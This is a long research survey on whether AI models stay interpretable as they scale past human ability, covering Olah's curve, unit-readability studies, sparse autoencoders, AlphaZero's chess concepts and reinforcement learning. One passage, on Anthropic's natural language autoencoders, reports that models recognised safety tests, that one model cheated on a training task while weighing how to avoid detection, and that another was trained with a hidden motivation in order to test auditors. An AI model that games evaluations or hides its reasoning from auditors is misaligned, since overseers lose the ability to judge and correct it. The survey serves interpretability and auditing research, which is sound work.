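The three conditions for a readable model also apply to a single feature, if "small enough to survey" means that people can check everything the feature depends on. The first and third features in this table are real, and the other two are invented:

| Feature | People can learn the concept | Tools recover it | Small enough to survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron for JavaScript | Yes | Yes | Yes |
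| A direction active on 300 weather maps with nothing in common that forecasters can find | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feature for country names in Supreme Court citations | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Judging whether a statement is true, split into 100,000 features for different topics | Yes | Yes | No |

Dravid and colleagues tested the JavaScript neuron on a collection of code in six programming languages. They chose it beforehand because an AI system had labelled it as JavaScript-related from its strongest examples in ordinary web text and code. The neuron's score was near-perfect, but it doesn't show how the neuron responds to a close relative of JavaScript outside those six languages.

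The citation feature is easy to understand, but Paulo and Belrose found it in only one of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. Each feature in the last row is easy to read on its own, but nobody could be sure they had checked them all, and a model might judge truth differently on a topic nobody had looked at.

### Olah's curve

The best-known prediction about scale and readability is a curve that Chris Olah drew for Evan Hubinger, who described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. It plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are, and it has no data points. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient that shows how much it matters. Somewhat larger models are confusing, which Olah attributed to their lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need and using muddled approximations instead.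 As capacity grows, he expected the concepts to become crisper until about human level, then stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

The evidence for the rising part came from image classifiers, where Olah had found the concepts in InceptionV1 clearer than those in AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The decline beyond human level was a guess. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called Hubinger's summary pretty accurate and explained what he meant by alien. He expected concepts that are extremely useful to anyone who learns them but take more and more effort to learn. He had already met mild cases in ordinary vision models, which had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. On this account, models past human level would become steadily harder to read, with no point at which they become unreadable.

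Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, later reviewed the post and was not convinced by the comparison of classifiers. Researchers had recognised what looked like human concepts in these networks, but mostly didn't know how the networks computed them. When researchers searched widely for the image that would excite a neuron most, the result was often bizarre and unrecognisable, which suggests that they had misunderstood what the neuron represents. Filan's main objection is that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't work out the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry. Olah's team had by then published detailed explanations of parts of InceptionV1, but they had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale.

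Hubinger suspected that readability declines past human level only because the curve assumes an unaided human reader. With an "amplified overseer", a person using AI systems to extend what they can understand, he thought readability might keep rising or at least level off. This help wouldn't change the model being read, and people would have to trust the AI systems providing it, which is a problem if those systems might have the flaws people are looking for.

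### Image networks tested on people

A difference in readability can come from the models themselves or from the tools people have built to read them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) rates 21 attention methods and related designs for interpretability, and acknowledges that the ratings mainly reflect which tools researchers have developed for each design. Measuring the effect of size therefore requires applying the same tools to models of different sizes.

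Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this with human participants. They compared nine image networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, trained on between about 1 million and 400 million images, and picked 84 units at random in each. The test for a unit worked as follows:

1. The participant sees nine images that excite the unit strongly and nine that excite it hardly at all.
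2. Two new images appear, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the one that excites the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

When the examples were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs were harder. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions more closely resembled people's, were no more readable.

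The figure of 80% also makes the units seem better understood than they were, because participants were tested only on the new images that drew the most extreme responses from a unit, out of more than a million. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with images that were less extreme but still at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated images.

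Testing people is too expensive for more than a few networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. The program picks whichever new image looks more like the unit's strong examples. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.98 across the nine original networks and at 0.80 across individual units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The study then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

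Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a single network, average readability jumped during the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with detectors for more complex things. An early detector might respond to the colour blue, which is a weak clue that a picture shows a fish. If they are right, readability declined partly because the later concepts take longer to grasp from nine pictures, and people might still learn them with more effort.

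These results count against the rising part of Olah's curve, at least for single units in image networks. They also cast doubt on the curve's main evidence, which came from InceptionV1. This model, also known as GoogLeNet, ranked first among all 835 networks, so the apparent rise in readability with capability may reflect one unusually readable network.

Both studies looked at individual units, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state this assumption explicitly. A network can fail such a test and still have clear features along other directions, as the rotated network shows. The features in a larger network might be less aligned with its neurons but no stranger. A first check in the 2024 study found sparse autoencoder features no more readable than the original units, but the comparison was small and exploratory. Today's leading models are also far larger than the networks in the 2023 study.

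### Explaining language models with language models

OpenAI tried a similar approach for text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each token, and wrote a short explanation such as "references to films and characters". A model then predicted the neuron's responses to text from this explanation alone. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real responses.

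The team produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. The method lets researchers vary the model writing the explanations and the model being explained separately. OpenAI reported that scores rose with the capability of the model writing the explanations, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell as the model being explained grew larger, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. One possible reason is that neurons in later layers are harder to explain. If both models improve together, the net effect on scores depends on which improves faster, and a rising score would not show that the models being explained had become clearer.

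Explained models also scored better when the team trained them with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Readability may therefore depend on design choices unrelated to capability, as the comparison of attention designs in Pythia and Qwen also suggests.

### A clearer minority and a growing remainder

An average over all neurons can hide opposite trends. Dravid and colleagues divided the neurons of language models and vision models into those with a counterpart in another model and those without. In language models, they measured how selective each neuron was, meaning whether its output strongly affected a few words or slightly affected many. The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed nearly unselective. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether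 the images had a single visual feature in common. As models grew, GPT-5.4 found a common feature for a larger proportion of the shared neurons and a smaller proportion of the rest.

Their mathematical model explains why sharing and selectivity should go together. Let *s* be the variation in a neuron that comes from its main feature, divided by the variation that comes from everything else. If two models mix in unrelated features, the correlation between their neurons for the same main feature is

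correlation = 1 / √[(1 + 1/*s*ᴬ)(1 + 1/*s*ᴮ)]

If *s* is 4 in both models, the main feature accounts for 80% of each neuron's variation and the correlation is 0.8. If *s* is 0.25, the correlation is only 0.2, and the match would be easy to miss. Searching for shared neurons therefore tends to find the clean ones. The model also predicts that shared neurons become cleaner with size. If the number of shared neurons grows as *N*^0.6, the middle of the measured range, their average *s* grows roughly as *N*^0.4, so it would be about 2.5 times as high in a model with ten times as many neurons.

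This could explain why Olah found clearer concepts in a better network while studies of randomly chosen units found no improvement. A researcher who looks for striking neurons will find more and cleaner ones in a larger model. A random sample will consist mostly of less striking neurons, whose share grows with model size. In the study of 835 networks, the best units likewise scored about the same across networks, and most of the difference between networks came from the worst units.

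Shared neurons are important to a model's predictions. When Dravid and colleagues switched off 2,672 of them in Pythia-160M, about 7% of its neurons, its predictions became much worse than when they switched off the same number of other neurons. As Pythia models got larger, their shared neurons also shifted towards specialised subjects, with code and mathematics making up a growing share of the text that activated them most strongly.

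This is the most favourable evidence for premise 3 from ordinary models, but it concerns selectivity, which is only part of readability. Tools can easily isolate a neuron that responds to exactly one thing, and its selectivity score would be just as high even if people had no concept of that thing. The vision test checks for a recognisable feature, but it relies on a model's answers, and Dravid and colleagues treat their measures as rough stand-ins. The unshared neurons also matter because they hold the rarer features.

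### Models trained to be readable

Developers can also make readability part of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built language models this way at the company Guide Labs. An AI system first labelled the training text with about 33,000 concepts. During training, the model had to recognise these concepts as well as predict text. Just before the output, it rewrites its representation as a sum:

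representation = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part uses the 33,000 labelled concepts. The unknown part contains further, unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training. The residual is whatever neither part captures. The model computes its score for each possible next word from the sum of these three parts, so one can calculate exactly how much each part contributed.

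Madsen and colleagues trained such models across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. With more computation, the models recognised the labelled concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better and relied less on the residual. The words that each concept made more likely also fitted its label better, although training did not directly reward this. The restriction reduced performance somewhat, but the loss did not grow with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

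One of their measures needs careful reading. "Concept contribution" is the share of a prediction that does not come from the residual:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Suppose the known concepts, which have human labels, contribute 3 to a word's score, the unknown ones 6 and the residual 1. The measure is then 0.9, even though the known concepts supply only 30% of the total. A rise in the measure shows that the residual's share is shrinking, but the model might be relying more and more on unknown concepts.

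The experiments show that larger models need not be less readable if developers train for readability, at least up to 8 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about ordinary models, which premise 3 is about, because the training rewarded most of what the team then measured. The list of concepts is also fixed and far smaller than the billion or more that Amodei thought a model might contain. Since the labels come from documents written mostly by people, a concept that people lack could appear only in the unknown part or the residual.

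### What the dictionaries leave out

When researchers read an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder, there is also a residual that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the comparison of training methods on GPT-2, this residual was 11 to 17% of the variation.

A small remainder can still hide a lot. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the representation whenever it is active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the total variation is 100. The feature then accounts for about

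(1/10,000) × 1² / 100 = 1/1,000,000

of the variation. A dictionary that explained 99.9% of it could lack a thousand such features, provided they vary independently. A feature for deception might well be this rare.

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah at OpenAI, suggested that a readable version of a network should be able to replace the original without any loss of accuracy. This standard is stricter than good reconstruction because it would rule out dictionaries that reproduce most of the numbers but lose something the network needs. It would still miss rare features, since accuracy, like reconstruction error, is an average.

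Readability scores for dictionary features exclude all of the remainder and often part of the dictionary. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, has an AI system rate 100 features for each method, chosen at random from those that are active strongly enough and in enough contexts. The filter is reasonable, since a feature with two or three examples is hard to judge. But the average then covers only the features that passed, so a method could score well even if much of the model remained unexplained or was captured by features too rare to rate.

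The evidence on larger models is hard to interpret for similar reasons. If Amodei's estimate is right, the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet cover about 3% of the model's concepts or less. When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same model, the runs had a smaller share of features in common for Llama 3 8B than for a small Pythia model. That might mean that larger models are harder to read reliably, but the dictionary for Llama was also four times as large, which could explain the drop by itself. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary model size and dictionary size independently and measure the remainder each time.

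### Putting internal states into words

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features that experts then have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that produces ordinary text instead. It uses two further copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives a representation from the model and writes an explanation of it in words.
2. The second copy receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the representation.
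3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt representation is close to the original.

As training went on, the explanations became more informative and easier to rebuild from. For instance, when the model was completing a rhyming couplet, the explanations included the rhyme "rabbit" before the model wrote it.

Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, partly to find out whether the models behaved well in safety tests only because they recognised them as tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations mentioned signs of a test 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned them in its own writing. The figure was 26% on a common set of programming problems, and less than 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to the use of their data. In one case where Mythos Preview had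 cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

Nobody can check the 16% or the 26% directly, because there is no independent record of what a model suspects. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool isn't just finding suspicion everywhere. Anthropic also tested the tool on a case with a known answer, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the paper on the method, used AI agents as auditors to identify the motivation behind these habits. Without access to the training data, the agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability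 tools.

The model was the same in both conditions, so the tools clearly improved, but this doesn't show that newer Claude models are easier to read than older ones. The auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model's flaw showed up in dozens of visible habits.

The explanations can also be false. In one example, the tool described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic can catch such errors by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. The company therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each representation it explains, so Anthropic considers it impractical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

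The tool resembles the AI assistance Hubinger had in mind in one respect. Its explainer starts as a copy of the model, so a more capable model comes with a more capable explainer. But the explainer may also inherit the model's faults, and the training reward doesn't require it to use words the way a human reader would understand them. The two copies could come to use a phrase in their own way, which would help the second copy rebuild the representation but mislead people.

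This matters most for concepts that people lack. The explainer has to express such a concept in existing words, either by describing it at length or by naming the nearest familiar concept. Naming a familiar concept should make the rebuilt representation less accurate, which would at least warn people that the explanation was off. But if the two copies had developed their own meanings for words, the reconstruction could be excellent even though people would read a fluent sentence about a familiar concept that the model was not using.

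## Models that exceed people or learn without imitating them

Most of the models in the previous sections learned from data that people made or selected, and few of them outperform people at their tasks. Stronger models may differ in both respects. Some evidence about them comes from a chess program that taught itself, from models that resemble people less as they become more accurate, and from language models whose later training rewards results instead of imitation.

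### Human chess concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Together, the network and the search play far better than any person.

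McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked whether the network had nevertheless formed concepts that chess players use. For each concept and each layer, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from the network's representation *z*:

estimate = *w* · *z* + *b*

The representation has 16,384 numbers, and a penalty pushed most of the weights in *w* to zero to limit how much the probe could compute on its own. The team fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They reported *r*², which is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

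Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formula for judging positions includes human ideas such as king safety. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75 by the tenth of 20 layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead even without search. A second training run gave very similar results.

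This is some of the best evidence against the view that networks have human concepts only because they learn from human data. But chess is an unusually favourable case because people invented the game, its rules are simple and complete, and a person and a program face the same problem on the same board. Also, the probes could find only concepts that people had already defined.

Some concepts did not show up clearly. Several concepts about pawns had an *r*² near zero. The penalty may partly explain this, since information about pawns is spread over many squares. For Stockfish's measure of threats, the fit in well-trained networks peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Researchers who looked only at the last layers could wrongly conclude that the concept was missing.

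A poor fit can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. The network's evaluation differed from that of the human-designed formula for a reason any chess player can understand.

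### Concepts that chess players lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. Their method had four steps:

1. Select positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move, since these probably involve something the program learned late.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines it rejects. Find a direction *v*, with few nonzero entries, that separates them at every move. If the plan is to increase something, this means *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one.
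3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions that exemplify the concept, and train it on some of them. It should improve on the remaining positions more than a copy trained on random positions does.
4. Test whether the concept is new. Try to rebuild *v* from the directions the network uses when it processes human games, and then from those it uses for its own games. Keep the concept only if its own games give the better reconstruction.

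The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

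| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are out of 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the gains were five, three, two and one puzzles. Together, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero positions instead. Some of the improvement may come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second test.

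One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which later let White sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had missed all four of the original puzzles for this concept, and then solved two of the four new ones.

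Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later one, because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often differs from people in when it applies a concept and how much weight it gives that concept. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, and these rules affect which plans they consider.

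Someone who recognised AlphaZero's features for space and king safety might still predict the wrong move if they assumed that the program weighs those features as a person would.

### What the selection for teachable concepts leaves unknown

The study shows that people can probably learn some of what only a superhuman system knows. It can't show how much they could learn, because the team kept only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. The discarded 97.6% may include meaningless directions, concepts that apply to a single position and concepts that earlier versions already had. They may also include real concepts that are too hard to teach with examples. Only this last group would make AlphaZero unreadable, and the 97.6% figure doesn't show how large it is.

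The test also used a neural network as the student. This was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, so it might learn a concept that no person could. It might also fail to learn one that a grandmaster could understand. The method only considered concepts that correspond to a single direction with few nonzero entries.

The novelty test has a similar limitation. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents human games and its own games, and does not examine what human players know. Players might understand an idea but rarely reach a position where they can use it.

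The grandmasters also never read AlphaZero's representations. Researchers used the directions to choose the puzzles, and the players learned from moves and continuations. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan described a similar situation in Go. Players had learned a lot from the moves and winning probabilities of Go programs, but Filan didn't know of anyone learning something new about Go by looking inside them. Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, had concepts that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort.

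### Checking a feature that has no name

Researchers can test whether a feature is meaningful before anyone has a word for it. One way is to strengthen it and see what the model does. Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's representation towards a concept's direction:

new *z* = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*

Here α and β set the size of the shift. The team tried this on puzzles that chess experts had grouped by strategic theme. Strengthening the direction for a theme could help AlphaZero solve more puzzles with that theme, and directions that had done better in earlier tests helped more. This showed that the program uses such directions to choose its moves, which a probe can't show because it only detects that information is present.

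Researchers can also relate an unnamed feature to ones they already understand. The concept behind the bishop manoeuvre was closely connected to AlphaZero's directions for space and for recapturing pieces. Such connections help people start investigating a concept, though they don't fully define it.

Models trained on proteins or genomes raise the same problem, because they may detect patterns that biologists have not described. Suppose a protein model has a feature that responds to a short stretch in each of 40 proteins, and no database records anything these stretches have in common. Researchers could check whether the stretches fold into the same shape or whether evolution has preserved them in related species. They could also alter one of the stretches in the laboratory and measure how the protein's function changes. For a feature in a genome model, they could alter the DNA where it is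 active and see which genes the cell then uses more or less. If the tests find nothing, the feature may be an artefact, or it may represent something the tests didn't measure. Finding the same feature in another model wouldn't settle this, since scientific models can converge on a pattern that nobody understands.

### Better language models and human reading times

Language models learn from human text, but the larger ones can become less like human readers in some respects. When people read, they spend longer on words they didn't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its *surprisal*:

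surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model's word probabilities roughly match people's expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long people spend on each word.

Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the larger ones did steadily worse. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and names. A model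 trained on thousands of articles about a subject may expect a rare name that slows down an ordinary reader.

The amount of training matters too. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of current sizes predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training and then got worse. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites later work that found the same trend after the test passages were filtered out of the training text, which suggests that the trend is not just a result of large models having seen those passages.

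Part of the explanation may be what reading times measure. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) used eye-tracking data from 470 people and found that reading times correlated best with simple statistics, such as how common a word is or how often it follows the word before it. Statistics that used more of the preceding words correlated less well. The Pythia models also fit reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics.

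Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers' eyes usually move on before the brain has finished combining a word with its context. Reading times would then reflect a quick and shallow part of human comprehension. A model could predict reading times poorly and still interpret the text much as people eventually do.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that earlier studies were mistaken to use only the model's final predictions. They applied the model's output step directly to the representation from a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. When they used the best layer from each model, larger models generally predicted human data at least as well as smaller ones. Early layers fit fast measures such as eye movements, while later layers fit slower ones, including a brain signal that peaks about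 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

Choosing the best layer gives large models an advantage, because they have more layers to choose from. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) also points out that the study chose the best layer and measured its fit on the same data. But Kuribayashi and colleagues found that in many of the larger models, most internal layers beat the best earlier result for the same model family, so the finding doesn't depend on a few layers that fit well by chance. Larger models still did worse in several languages and on one dataset in which readers had to choose between two possible next words.

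The trend in final predictions also has exceptions. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that the medium-sized GPT-2 consistently predicted reading times better than the small one on a large dataset released in 2025. Overall, the evidence that larger models diverge from people is stronger for their final predictions than for the steps that lead to them.

### Accurate vision models and the visual cortex

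A similar reversal has been found in vision. For years, researchers using linear maps like those in the fMRI studies of language models found that more accurate image classifiers also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues related to faces, while the best-matching units in a highly accurate network often responded to the background. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, but they showed which parts of each image the neurons responded to.

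*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a later analysis of more networks, reports that networks matched the brain better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. As accuracy rose past a certain point, networks relied less on those parts and more on clues such as background textures.

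A network that resembles the human brain less isn't necessarily harder to read. For example, some vision models use watermarks to classify photographs. People don't recognise objects this way, but a researcher who found a feature for watermarks would understand it at once, because a watermark is a simple concept.

The 2023 study also trained six networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary networks did. The networks' designs were therefore not the main obstacle. But the improvement came from additional human data, so it doesn't suggest that networks will become more human-like by themselves.

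Later studies mostly found a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. They described the match *S* as a function of the amount of training data, model size or computation *X*:

*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10^λ)^−α

*E* is the highest level the match can approach, and the other constants determine how quickly it does so. With positive *A* and α, this curve can only rise or level off, so it could not represent a decline. However, models that the team had not used to fit the curves also followed them, which suggests that the plateau isn't just a product of the formula.

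Some measures of resemblance to humans still improve with scale. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that models' behaviour kept becoming more human-like after their match with neurons levelled off. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports that larger versions of the vision model DINOv3 better predicted activity in higher brain regions. Versions trained on photographs of everyday scenes also did better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells, which fits the explanation that human data contribute to the resemblance.

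A plateau can also mean that the measure has reached its limit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best vision models predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. Once models reach that level, the measure can hardly show whether newer ones are becoming more or less human-like.

### Training that rewards results

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word of mostly human text. Developers may then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good results. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the results. Because the model can get the reward without reasoning as people do, this training could lead it away from human concepts.

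So far, reinforcement learning seems to change representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained a model with each method to similar performance on a new task. Similarity to the original model, measured by a version of CKA that considers only near neighbours, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. *PRISM* (2026) found that CKA between models before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 in every layer. An earlier stage of additional training changed the representations more.

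*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked the directions for several concepts relevant to a model's values and social behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning shifted some of them and made them harder to separate, while reinforcement learning left the directions largely unchanged. A tool that reads such a concept in the original model would therefore probably still work after reinforcement learning.

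*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a crosscoder to learn a common dictionary for an original model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that seemed specific to one model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer. These counts are uncertain because, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes, many features crosscoders attribute to one model turn out to be shared concepts.

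In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on representations from the original model and from every saved stage of reinforcement learning. Each feature keeps the same direction throughout, so researchers can see whether training strengthens, weakens or introduces it. Du then recovered about 80% of the performance gain by adjusting the relevant features in the original model, without retraining it. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves how the model uses abilities it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly argues that the original model can already carry out steps such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, and that later training teaches it when to use them.

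The changes are sometimes large enough to matter. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved the overall arrangement of inputs but permanently changed which ones were close together. CKA would barely detect such a change because it depends mainly on a few broad distinctions. Prolonged reinforcement learning also shifted the individual numbers in the representation, although a different kind of further training reversed this. A researcher who relied on the old positions of individual neurons might misread the new model, at least until that further training.

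These results are encouraging for the next few models, but less so for later ones that train mainly on outcomes. The models studied all began with concepts learned from human text that they could reuse, whereas AlphaZero started with none. Much longer reinforcement learning might reward concepts that the original model lacks. The 20% of the gain that Du did not recover could come from such concepts, or from the limitations of adjusting features by hand.

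### Readable proofs and unreadable methods

Language models of late 2026 exceed people in parts of mathematics and have solved problems that had been open for decades. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, even if nobody knows how the model found it. Mathematicians may study the proof and learn new ideas from it, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves.

However, the proof is an output, and people can understand it without understanding the model's internal representations. It shows why a theorem is true, but not what led the model to that approach or which features it used to reject others. The model may have written the final argument in familiar terms because people or their software had to be able to check it. Researchers could test readability more directly by comparing the model's features on problems that mathematicians had solved long ago with its features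 on problems they had not solved. If the unexplained part of its representations were larger on the second kind, this would be an early sign of concepts that people lack.

### Why a trend below human level can mislead

Suppose researchers measure the readable share of models at different levels of capability, with an error of about 3 percentage points, and that *x* is a model's capability divided by human level. These two invented formulas would then fit their results about equally well up to human level:

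continued readability: 50 + 20*x*

later decline: 50 + 20*x* − 2*x*⁴

| Capability relative to people | Continued readability | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 58% |

The formulas differ by at most 2 points up to human level, which is less than the measurement error, but by 32 points at twice human level. More measurements of weaker models could reduce the error, but they couldn't rule out a cause that acts only beyond human level. Olah's curve has this general shape, and the data so far don't exclude either a continued rise or a later fall.

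Trends of this kind have already misled researchers. Vision models matched the brain better as their accuracy rose toward 70%, but that relationship changed in more accurate models. Early work on reading times found that better language models predicted human readers better, and that relationship also changed once researchers tested more capable models. Both trends concern resemblance to people, so they don't show that readability will follow the same course, but they show that extrapolating from weaker models can be unreliable.

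AI systems also don't surpass people in every field at once. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess but can't process language, and a language model may surpass experts in one branch of mathematics while falling short of them in another. Researchers could therefore apply the same tools to successive versions of a model as it overtakes people in one field, and check whether the unexplained part grows faster there than in fields where people are still ahead. The versions of AlphaZero saved during training, which range from random to superhuman play, are one such series. In McGrath and colleagues' probes, the fit to Stockfish's overall score, which comes from a human-designed formula, stopped improving after about 128,000 of a million training steps, so later training did not bring the network's judgement closer to that formula.
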